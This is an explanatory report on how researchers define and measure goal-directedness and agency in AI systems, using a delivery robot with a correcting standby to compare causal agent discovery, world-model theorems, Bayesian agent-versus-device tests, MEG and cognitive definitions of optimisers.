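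They treat reinforcement learning the same way. A program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and engineers usually freeze the resulting policy when training ends. A frozen policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so it isn't an agent. But training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the system that includes training as an agent.

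These verdicts differ from those of the 1940s engineers, who called a machine purposeful if it corrected its errors. A thermostat corrects for an open window because it responds to changes in temperature, but it doesn't respond to changes in what its switch does. Likewise, a robot with the fixed rule "if the recipient is on the left, take the left door" can follow the recipient from room to room, but it will fail if the left door starts to lead somewhere else.

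Counting the creation process makes sense. The thermostat switches the heater on in the cold because this warms the room, but the designer, not the thermostat, took that effect into account. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

However, the training process as a whole may have a different goal from the agent it produces. The CoinRun agent discussed earlier ran to the end of each level and ignored the coin in front of it, but training with coins in many places produced an agent that did go for the coin. Training and policy together therefore adapt to where the coin is, which suggests that their goal is the coin. An evaluator who expected the first agent to pursue coins on that basis would be wrong, so she has to test the finished system to know what it will do.

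Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' online summary, objected that the definition requires us to know what counts as a policy. He doubted that there are right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts, or whether an ant that fights for its colony represents a desire to save its queen. He thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

Everitt answered that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He wanted to distinguish such cases from "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves, as humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He also pointed out that if a situation repeats, we can identify the policy from how behaviour in later rounds depends on the results of earlier ones. This is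 reasonable for a mouse in a laboratory, but less helpful for a system that faces a situation only once.

### Models that adapt within a conversation

Companies usually fix a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, before they release it, but the model can still change its behaviour when its actions start to have different effects. For example, a coding agent might see from an error message that a command which used to save files now deletes them, and use a different command from then on.

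Whether the model's policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. If it means the complete rule from everything the model has read to what it writes next, the policy hasn't changed, because training fixed that rule, including the model's reaction to the error message. The policy has changed if the word means the rule the model follows for the rest of the conversation, given what it has read so far. The second meaning seems better for this purpose. Under the first, even a person might never count as adapting, because we could describe her as following one fixed rule from her whole life so far to her next action.

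Systems differ in how quickly they adapt. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat when she notices the cold with a species that may grow warmer fur over many generations. They follow Dennett in classifying agents by whether the agents adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, since people can teach them things in the prompt. For a coding agent, an evaluator could report whether it adapts within a conversation, only after retraining, or only when its developers redesign it.

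A tester must also check that the model is responding to changed effects and not just to different words. MacDermott and colleagues mention a model that fits its answers to the user's political views. The model may be trying to please the user or earn reward, or it may just be continuing the text in the same style. The tester could tell the model that this user enjoys being contradicted. If it is trying to please the user, it should now disagree with her more often.

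### Swapping the rooms

Suppose the delivery robot, like the mouse, aims for a door and enters it with probability 0.8, but otherwise goes through the other. A builder then swaps the rooms behind the doors, and someone tells the robot. If it keeps aiming for the same door, the parcel arrives with probability 0.2 + 0.8r, where r is again the standby's reliability. If it aims for the other door, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2r. Switching doors therefore raises the probability by 0.6(1 − r), which is 0.6 with no standby, 0.06 when r is 0.9, and zero when r is 1.

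A robot that is unaware of the standby expects to gain 0.6 from adapting, whatever r is, so it does. If it knows that r is 1, it has no reason to adapt, even though its goal is still to have the parcel arrive. If the evaluator switches the standby off and tells the robot, the gain is 0.6 again and the robot changes doors. If she doesn't tell it, the robot keeps aiming for the wrong door and delivers only a fifth of the parcels.

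The mouse can find out about the ice from repeated trials, but this may not work for the robot. If the robot learns only from whether parcels arrive, it can't detect the swap when the standby is perfect, because every parcel arrives both before and after. It has to notice an empty room or hear about the swap from someone.

A real robot may also adapt only if it gains more than a tiny amount by doing so. Suppose making a new map is as bad for it as missing three deliveries, and it has 100 trips left. Adapting gains 60(1 − r) deliveries over those trips, so a new map is worthwhile only if r is below 0.95.

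The table shows what four robots should do after the swap. All of them know about the swap, and all except the second know whether the standby is working.

| Robot | Standby off | Perfect standby |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the parcel delivered | changes doors | has no reason to change |
| Wants the parcel delivered, but is unaware of the standby | changes doors | changes doors |
| Wants to deliver the parcel itself | changes doors | changes doors |
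| Follows a fixed routine | doesn't change | doesn't change |

When the standby is perfect, the first robot does not respond to the swap, which is useful evidence. Delivery then does not depend on the robot's choice, much as the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. As in Ward and colleagues' test of guaranteeing an outcome, a robot that stops adapting in this situation was probably adapting to secure delivery. The second and third robots behave alike until the evaluator tells the second about the standby.

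Swapping the rooms while the standby is off is a joint intervention, since it changes two mechanisms at once. Kenton and colleagues' procedure includes such interventions. It tests whether the robot's policy responds to the swap under every setting of the other variables, including one in which the standby is idle. The policy responds in that setting, which is enough for the procedure to draw an arrow. A complete run would therefore identify the robot as an agent despite a perfect standby. An evaluator who swaps the rooms and changes nothing else has run only one of the required tests.

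Kenton and colleagues also discuss a system in which a human can override an agent's decisions. They find an arrow from the override rule to the agent's policy, because the agent would usually do worse if it ignored what it knew about the rule. A similar arrow between the standby and the robot would show that the robot takes its supervisor into account.

### What if the standby isn't in the model?

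Suppose the evaluator doesn't know that there is a standby. Her model contains only the recipient's position, the door the robot aims for, the door it enters and whether the parcel arrives. She swaps the rooms and assumes that this has changed how delivery depends on the door. But with a perfect standby, the parcel arrives whichever door the robot enters, both before and after the swap. A robot that knows about the standby doesn't react to the swap, so she concludes that its choice of door isn't a decision.

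This doesn't contradict Kenton and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that she can make delivery follow any rule, including "the parcel arrives only through the left door". She would have to disable the standby to do that, even if her model has no variable for it. Kenton and colleagues say that without this assumption the procedure can still find a decision, but only if some available intervention changes the agent's best policy. A hidden standby may leave her with no such intervention.

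Before she concludes anything from the robot's lack of response, she should push it through the wrong door a few times. If the parcels still arrive, something else is delivering them, and her swap hasn't tested what she meant to test.

Leaving out other variables can be less serious. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the utility if we leave out the readings, or the decision if we leave out the blueprint instead. Kenton and colleagues consider each description reasonable in its context. Similarly, if an evaluator recorded only doors and not deliveries, she might conclude that the robot wants to go through the recipient's door for its own sake.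 She would be wrong about the goal but would still notice that the robot was pursuing something.

Including the standby can cause a different problem if it is also an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot that share one utility. Their procedure finds the right arrows between mechanisms, but then assigns every decision to a single agent. It would probably also treat a robot and a human standby as one agent if they shared the goal of getting the parcel delivered. The warehouse manager sees them that way too, but a safety evaluator needs to know what each would do without the other.

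### What adaptable agents must have learned

A system that adapts to one change may have learned only how to handle that change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that adapts to very many changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. If we know what the agent would do under a large enough set of changes, we can work out which variables affect its utility, how they affect each other and with what probabilities.

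The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a robot can't see the recipient, but has learned the probability that she is in the left room. We don't know this probability, x. We tell the robot that, with probability m, someone will move her to the right room if she isn't already there. She is then on the left with probability (1 − m)x, and the robot should switch from the left door to the right one when this falls below 0.5. If it switches at m = 0.2, then x must be 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Richens and Everitt's algorithm runs many tests of this kind and combines the results into a complete model.

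The theorem also covers imperfect agents. If the agent does slightly worse than the best possible policy, the reconstructed model is slightly inaccurate and may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, a good enough causal model is sufficient to find good policies after such changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

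The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with every *local* change to the environment's variables, meaning one that alters a variable without making it depend on others, and with every random mixture of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. Coping with unknown changes is harder, so whatever knowledge the easier task requires, the harder one requires too.
- Some changes in the environment make a different policy best.
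- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment on the way to its utility, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis and someone scores it.

There are exceptions even then, but they require finely tuned probabilities. The last assumption excludes the corridor with a correcting standby, because the robot's choice affects what the standby does and therefore whether the parcel arrives. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does so. The 2026 paper also describes how an agent can plan when it doesn't know what has changed, by tracking how likely each possible change is. A robot could use this approach if it suspected that someone had switched off the standby.

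Engineers had long hoped for a result of this kind. Richens and Everitt point out that a 1970 theorem, which supposedly proved that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it, shows only that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. That could mean doing the same thing in every state.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) is about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Its example is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well between these two routes, the robot must know how likely each is to work. The proof uses similar choices. For instance, we can ask an agent to bring about either "at most k successes in n attempts" or "more than k successes", and see which it tries for. If its choice changes when k is around 80 and n is 100, each attempt probably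 succeeds about 80% of the time.

In this theorem, P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. The agent can pursue goals with up to n successive steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. The error in our estimate of P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.8 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. The agent's ability to plan ahead is essential, since the paper also proves that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any such model.

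In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the estimates were good even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and, if δ is below one half, to agents that act partly at random. It also showed that an agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the 2025 theorem required.

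An agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to new goals. Suppose a lamp is always on when the recipient is in her room. A robot can use the lamp to find her for many different purposes without knowing whether she switches it on or it attracts her. If someone else switches the lamp on, the robot needs to know which is true.

The phrase "world model" can suggest more than these theorems prove. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for many things, from learned simulators to programs that generate video. In the 2025 theorem, it means only approximate probabilities for what follows each action. We can recover these from the agent's policy, but this doesn't prove the agent uses them to plan.

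### A general ability or a list of responses?

These results help somewhat to distinguish a general ability to find fallback routes from a list of stored responses. Suppose one robot has a causal model of its building and another has a table listing what to do for each combination of obstacles. With ten obstacles that may each be present or absent, a complete table needs 1,024 entries, and with twenty it needs more than a million. The robot with the causal model may need to know only how each obstacle affects each route.

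If the table were complete, the two robots would behave identically, and we could reconstruct the same causal model from either. The theorems therefore can't show how a robot works out its responses. But they do rule out a robot that copes well with every change while its policy contains very little information about the environment.

The evaluator should test combinations that the developers are unlikely to have prepared for. She could jam the door, bar the window, and tell the robot that the standby is off and that the lift fails three times in ten. If the robot has only a short table of responses, it will soon meet a case that the table doesn't cover. A robot that understands each obstacle has a good chance of coping with all of them together. Success on a few dozen such tests is evidence of a general ability, although the theorems assume success on far more. If the system is a language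 model, a combination that is new to the evaluator may have appeared in its training data.

A robot can have a perfect causal model without having the goal of delivering parcels. Richens and Everitt assume that we already know the agent's utility function, and they point out that an agent can use the same causal model to pursue any other objective in the same environment. For example, a robot that knows every route by which a parcel can reach its recipient also knows which routes to block if its goal is to make the parcel go missing.

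## Can a goal be inferred from how well it predicts behaviour?

A robot that knows every route through its building might be trying to deliver parcels or to prevent their delivery, so an evaluator can't infer its goal from what it knows. But she can assume a goal, predict what the robot will do, and check how well the prediction matches its behaviour. Dennett defended this way of attributing goals, which he called the *intentional stance*. Under this stance, we treat a system as if it were a rational agent and predict its behaviour from its supposed beliefs and desires. Under the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Dennett thought we may say that a system wants something if saying so helps us predict what it does.

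The evaluator predicts what the robot does, not what happens to the parcel. In the main formal versions of the idea, a standby that only corrects the robot's mistakes makes no difference to the robot's apparent goal, as long as the standby sometimes fails. If it never fails, the robot no longer appears to have the goal.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the two stances as competing hypotheses. A *device* follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* chooses whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The paper applies this distinction to three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat could be either, since "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature"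 are about equally simple. The third example is a computer that plays Go. Describing AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose moves without searching ahead, as a device takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short.

Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and use Bayes' theorem:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. In the ideal version, a device's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Nobody can compute that version, so the experiments used a simpler one to model a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, each move depended on its last move and whatever was in front of it, while if it was an agent, it headed for one of the balloons.

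When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one that it was an agent. It still looked like an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because simple reactions could hardly have got it there. When it moved at random, it had a 92% probability of being a device.

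In one test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before it got there. The device hypothesis explained this better if agents could have only one goal, but the agent hypothesis explained it much better if they could occasionally switch goals. Similarly, a robot that gives up on a jammed door and goes to the window counts as switching goals if the evaluator's list of possible goals contains only "reach the door" and "reach the window", but not if the list includes "get the parcel delivered".

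We can also apply the method to the original corridor. We calculated the odds for this report from an invented record of 100 trips, in which the recipient is on each side 50 times and the robot chooses correctly 40 times on each side. The device hypothesis has two unknown numbers, which are how often the robot goes left when the recipient is on the left and how often it goes left when she is on the right. The agent hypothesis has only one, the robot's error rate. Because it has one fewer unknown number, the odds are about five to one in favour of an agent that wants the parcel delivered.

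A correcting standby with reliability r below 1 doesn't change these odds, because the modelled agent's choice depends only on which door is better, not on how much better it is. If r is 1, both doors are equally good, and an agent that wants delivery should choose at random. The same 100 choices by the robot then give odds of more than four million to one in favour of a device.

### Goals with a price

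The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy approaches the problem by making complicated goals pay for their complexity. *PreDCA*, another author's summary of a talk she gave, describes a plan for an AI that detects the agents around it, works out their utility functions, and then helps its user. She assigns each possible utility function U a probability in proportion to

2^(−K(U)) / (share of policies that do at least as well by U)

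Here K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A goal's score rises by one bit each time the share of equally good policies halves, and falls by one bit for each bit of that program's length. The gain is Yudkowsky's optimisation power, applied to policies instead of outcomes.

Suppose the robot makes no mistakes and has four possible policies: always go left, always go right, follow the recipient, or avoid her. Only following her delivers every parcel, so the share is a quarter and the goal of delivery gains two bits. With an unreliable standby, following her is still the best policy, so the goal still gains two bits. With a perfect standby, all four policies deliver every parcel, so the goal gains nothing. Describing any interesting goal would take more than two bits, so the formula is useful only for behaviour richer than a single choice of door.

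A contrived goal might still score highest. "Do exactly what this robot does" takes about as many bits to describe as the robot's own program. But if we pick policies by choosing every action at random, almost none will match a long record of the robot's behaviour, so this goal gains a very large number of bits.

Kosoy's related proposal avoids this by comparing the complexity of the goal with that of the policy. A policy has goal-directedness of at least g if any policy that does equally well is at least g bits more complex than the goal and the agent's beliefs together. A goal that only describes the policy is as complex as the policy, so it gives the policy almost no goal-directedness. The goal of winning at chess gives a much higher value, because the rules are far simpler than a program that wins in reasonable time. A short program could in principle win by searching every line of play,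 but this would take too long, so one version of her measure also counts computing time.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness. It compares how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour with how well chance does, rather than with a rival mechanical explanation.

To calculate MEG for a utility function U, we first consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each, we find the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. It represents a system with a certain degree of success at U, about which we assume nothing else. We then choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the system actually does, and subtract the score of a random guess:

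MEG = max E[log p(action) − log(1/n)]

In this formula, p(action) is the probability the predicting policy assigned to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions it could have taken. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and max means we use the best predictor. If the system makes several decisions, we add up their contributions.

For a single decision, the predicting policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β represents how rational the system is. When β is 0, the policy chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always chooses the best action. A negative β represents a system that prefers bad results.

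The mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has two options. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the best predictor has β = log 2 and also gives going towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible with two options, and one that chooses at random has a MEG of 0.

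MEG would also be 0.69 for a mouse that always avoided the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, because consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident. They mention that the score could be made negative for anything that does worse than chance. The corridor example requires negative scores, because otherwise the robot that heads for the wrong door four times in five scores the same as the original robot.

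### The robot's score

Without a standby, the robot faces the same problem as the mouse and also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss standbys, so the results for other values of r are new calculations from their definition.

With a correcting standby, the right door has an expected utility of 1 and the wrong door r. The predicting policy therefore chooses the right door with probability

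1 / (1 + e^(−β(1 − r)))

This equals 0.8 when β = log 4 / (1 − r). As long as r is below 1, that value of β fits the robot's behaviour exactly, and the robot's MEG is 0.19. At r = 1, the formula gives 0.5 for every β, so the goal of delivery predicts behaviour no better than chance and MEG is 0.

| Standby's reliability r | Best-fitting β | MEG for delivery | Score for delivery if β is always 1 |
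|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 13.9 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 1,386 | 0.19 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | all fit equally | 0 | 0 |

MEG is constant below r = 1 because multiplying all utilities by any nonzero number doesn't change it. A standby multiplies the difference between the doors by 1 − r, which is zero only when r = 1. The last column shows that if MEG depended on the scale of utility, it would fall as the standby improved, which was the main fault of the removal test.

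MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions can't causally influence a utility function, its MEG for that function is 0. The corridor at r = 1 doesn't quite fit this wording, because the robot's choice affects delivery through one route and the standby cancels the effect through another. But the proof relies only on every policy having the same expected utility, which is true here.

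The case r = 1 matters even though no real standby is perfect, because an evaluator has to estimate how the doors affect delivery. If r is 0.999 and she sends 100 parcels through the wrong door, there is a 90% chance that they all arrive. If they do, she would conclude that the doors are equally good and calculate a MEG of 0.

She can avoid this by measuring something closer to the robot. If utility is 1 when the robot is at the recipient's door and 0 otherwise, MEG is 0.19 for every r, including r = 1. The measurement has to include where the recipient was as well as whether the robot went left or right. The robot goes left half the time overall, so no fixed preference for left or right predicts its choices better than chance.

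MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why it helps to look closer to the decision. If a decision affects a distant result only through some intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the result, provided we allow every utility function over them. In their words, an agent directed towards next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". The evaluator can therefore look for evidence at the door, before the standby can mask it. But she won't learn from this whether the robot goes to the door to make the delivery or just likes being near the recipient.

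The constant 0.19 also depends on which options she allows the robot. Suppose the standby acts only when the robot stays away, and she counts staying in the cupboard as a third option, which the robot never takes. The three options are then worth 1, 0 and r. Changing r now changes the value of the third option relative to the other two, rather than only rescaling the utilities. The robot's MEG for delivery is 0.46 when r is 0, 0.29 when r is 0.5 and 0.06 when r is 0.95. With a standby that good, a robot that wants deliveries should quite often stay in the cupboard. This robot never does, so the goal predicts its behaviour less well.

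This is still better than the removal test, which gave the robot a score of −0.15 at r = 0.95. The fall in MEG is also reasonable if the robot knows about the standby. If it doesn't, the evaluator is predicting the robot's choices from information the robot doesn't have.

### A wider goal on the cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up, towards the cliff. It gets 10 points on a goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

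They widened the goal from one square to four and calculated MEG for the best policy at each width. In the known-utility version, they used the actual points as the utility function. In the unknown-utility version, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy.

| Goal squares | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
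| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Known-utility MEG fell by more than half when the goal widened from one square to three, then rose slightly at four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is wider, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system was trying to. Fallback routes also let more policies do well. In the corridor with an imperfect standby, however, one door remains better than the other, whereas in CliffWorld the extra goal squares make several ways of moving about equally good, so the goal no longer predicts which one the agent will choose.

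Unknown-utility MEG stayed high because the agent kept going to the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its path much better than the actual points did, but the agent may have had a wider goal and chosen the shortest way to it. Similarly, if a robot always uses the door because it is quicker than the window, "deliver through the door" predicts its behaviour better than "deliver". An evaluator will discover the wider goal only if she jams the door.

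In theory, the unknown-utility score can't be lower than the known-utility score if the network can represent the actual points. It was lower for a single goal square, probably because training had not found the best function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound in such cases.

In another experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. Both scores fell almost to zero as the share of random moves rose to 90%. When one move in ten was random, unknown-utility MEG was 26.1 but known-utility MEG was only 2.4. One likely reason is that MEG models an agent as avoiding its worst mistakes, whereas random moves are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. A robot that makes mistakes for mechanical reasons, such as a sticky wheel, may therefore seem less goal-directed than it is.

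A high MEG score can mislead too. If Filan's liver can only clear alcohol from his blood or leave it there, and always clears it, the goal of raising his bank balance predicts its behaviour perfectly. The liver's MEG is 0.69 for both this goal and low blood alcohol. To separate the two goals, we have to test whether the liver would act differently if its actions had different effects, which is the kind of test Kenton and colleagues use.

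MEG also describes behaviour only in the conditions where we measured it. If someone swaps the rooms and the robot keeps using its old routine, its MEG for delivery is still 0.19 unless we add the minus sign. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be the ones that predict behaviour well when conditions change, but leave this extension to future work.

### The mouse and the black hole

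Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures like MEG confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No strategy is better than another, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants to reach the hole is then exactly as successful as one that moves at random.

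The corridor with a perfect standby has the same structure as the black hole example, with the recipient's room in place of the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard think the theorem about causal influence may apply to the black hole, depending on what it means to affect a utility function. It does apply, because its proof needs only equal expected utilities, so every mouse has a MEG of 0 for reaching the hole. They point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in such cases, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true but not very worrying, because all the mice score 0. The more serious problem is that a mouse that really wanted to reach the hole would also score 0.

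MacDermott and colleagues have a good reply. They say we should treat MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean there is no goal. The black hole destroys the evidence, and so does a perfect standby if we look only at deliveries. They also warn against choosing variables badly. For example, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative, because any fixed way of behaving looks perfectly goal-directed towards itself.

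However, if MEG measures evidence for a goal, it can't also define what a goal is. Someone who follows Dennett seems unable to say that the mouse has a hidden goal, because for Dennett, attributing a goal is justified only by how useful it is for prediction. The natural answer is to count predictions about other situations too. "It wants to reach the black hole" doesn't help to predict what the mouse does today, but it would if the hole shrank and the mouse had to walk towards it. Likewise, "it wants the parcel delivered" helps to predict what the robot will do after someone unplugs the standby and tells the robot. A low MEG then means that the present situation doesn't test whether the goal is there.

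Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can specify goals precisely enough to measure them. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we could keep adding conditions. We can't tell which of these it wants from its behaviour in one grid. This objection is correct, but it applies to most attributions of goals, including those we make to people. An evaluator rarely needs to distinguish every version. She may need to know whether the robot wants the parcel delivered or wants to deliver it itself, but not whether it would accept a slightly smaller parcel.

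Their objection about other agents is a bigger problem for a standby. They imagine two mice that can observe each other's choices. What one mouse should do depends on how the other decides, which may in turn depend on the first mouse, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG treats the surroundings as a fixed set of probabilities, so we can use it with a standby whose reliability is always r. But a human supervisor may watch less closely once the robot has proved reliable. Her reliability then depends on the robot's policy, so it is no longer clear which value of r to use when we ask how well another policy would have done.

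Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. They argue that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. They don't call such measures useless, but they want researchers to state their assumptions and to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations. Other researchers first measure what a language model can do, then how much of that ability it uses for a task. This more directly separates a lack of skill from a failure to use it.

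### Whose beliefs should we use?

The example of Alice, who likes paintings but whose button secretly destroys them, is a problem for any attempt to infer goals from actual effects. Kosoy's formula would assign a high probability to the goal of destroying paintings, because few policies destroy as many as hers does and that goal is simple to describe.

MEG fails in a different way. Suppose Alice presses the button nine times out of ten when she has the chance. Her MEG is 0.37 both for creating paintings and for destroying them, since one utility function is the other multiplied by −1. This correctly indicates that her behaviour is related to paintings, but not whether she likes them. The signed version of MEG wrongly indicates that she is trying to destroy them.

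In the discussion of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, the commenter who invented Alice suggests considering all the worlds she might be in, given what she has seen. If the proofs she received about the button are genuine in 99 out of 100 of these worlds, pressing it usually creates paintings, and we correctly infer that she likes them.

This requires a *prior*, a judgement of how likely each world was before she saw any evidence. Using the same prior for everyone can lead us to infer the wrong goal. Suppose Bob lives in an identical room and also likes paintings, but never presses his button because he thinks that people who offer so many proofs are usually lying. If we assumed in our prior that such people are usually honest, we would wrongly conclude that he dislikes paintings. To infer both of their goals correctly, we need each person's own prior, so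 we again have to find out how each of them represents the world.

The formal measures can at least account for an agent's beliefs. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to be uncertain about its environment and to learn, though the observer must supply the prior. We can also calculate MEG in a causal model of what the robot believes. A robot that doesn't know about the perfect standby believes r is 0, and in that model it scores 0.19 for delivery. But a robot that knows about the standby and still keeps choosing the right door scores 0 in its own model too, because it believes that both doors lead to delivery.

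Inferring beliefs and goals together from behaviour is also difficult because different combinations can predict the same choices. "It wants the parcel delivered and doesn't know about the standby" predicts the robot's choices exactly as well as "it knows about the standby and wants to be at the recipient's door". An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by giving the robot convincing evidence of the standby and making it slightly harder to reach the right door. The robot should still make the effort only if it wants to be there. Similarly, the evaluator could show Alice film of the button destroying a painting. If Alice stops pressing it, she probably liked paintings all along.

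### Agency and frames of reference

David Abel and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, go further than Rajcic and Søgaard. They argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. A frame has to include a boundary between the system and its surroundings, a way of telling whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

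They argue that we need a principle for attributing goals because we can find a goal to fit any system. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives zero to everything even fits all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. MEG gives this function a score of 0, which seems right, but it does so by adopting the principle that a goal counts only if it predicts behaviour better than chance.

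Whether a system counts as adaptive depends on a similar choice. A robot that turns left when it sees the recipient on the left is adaptive if we count any change in its output as adaptation, but not if we count only changes to its rule.

Abel and his co-authors call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. At r = 1, the robot's MEG is 0 in a frame that records deliveries and 0.19 in a frame that records whether it reached the recipient's door. Both numbers are correct and consistent with the same behaviour. Suppose the standby breaks down overnight without the robot noticing. An evaluator who used the second frame, and noted whether the best-fitting β was positive or negative, could predict that this robot will deliver 80% of its parcels and the one that prefers the wrong door only 20%. An evaluator who recorded only deliveries would have no reason to expect a difference. Abel and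 his co-authors suggest that predictive power might be a good principle for choosing a frame, and by that principle the second frame is better.

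## What do experiments on trained networks and language-model agents show?

MEG and the removal test are both *behavioural*, meaning they depend on what a system does or on what happens when it is present. A *cognitive* definition depends on how the system arrives at its actions. This seems attractive when success doesn't reflect effort. A chess player who loses every game may still be working out which moves would help her win, and one who wins may be repeating moves from memory. If a perfect standby makes the delivery record useless, an evaluator can still examine the robot's internal workings.

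### Searching by an objective

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed an influential cognitive definition in 2019, under which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly.

This definition does not depend on whether a standby would have delivered the parcel anyway. Suppose the robot's program lists both doors, estimates how likely the parcel is to arrive through each, and picks the door with the higher estimate. The program searches by an explicit objective whether r is 0, 0.9 or 1, and would still do so if someone removed the robot's wheels.

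The definition is hard to apply to a trained neural network, which contains millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. It isn't clear what would count as an explicit objective among them, or in a human brain. The definition is also rather permissive in one respect, because it covers gradient descent, the procedure that trains most networks. Gradient descent searches for numbers that reduce an explicit measure of error, but it proceeds in small steps, without planning.

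A more serious difficulty is that a system can learn good responses without searching. For example, the designers of the robot with a table of responses to obstacles might have filled the table by trying many responses and keeping the ones that got parcels delivered. By Hubinger's definition, the design process would be an optimiser but the robot would not, even though it uses its fallback plan as reliably as a robot that searches.

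This distinction helps predict how the robot will cope with new obstacles, but it is less useful as a definition of having a goal. A table that exists because its entries lead to delivery seems directed at delivery in some sense, and a table for causing damage could be as dangerous as a search, at least in familiar conditions. It is probably better to treat search as one way of producing goal-directed behaviour, and to ask how many plans a system considers, whether it compares their outcomes, and how readily it revises them. Unlike a calculator, a navigation app that reroutes drivers around traffic does a little of this.

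To answer such questions about a network, researchers have to find out what its parts do. They often disable a part and see what changes, which is the removal test applied inside the system.

### Who moved the name?

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this method on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people, one of whom is named twice. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

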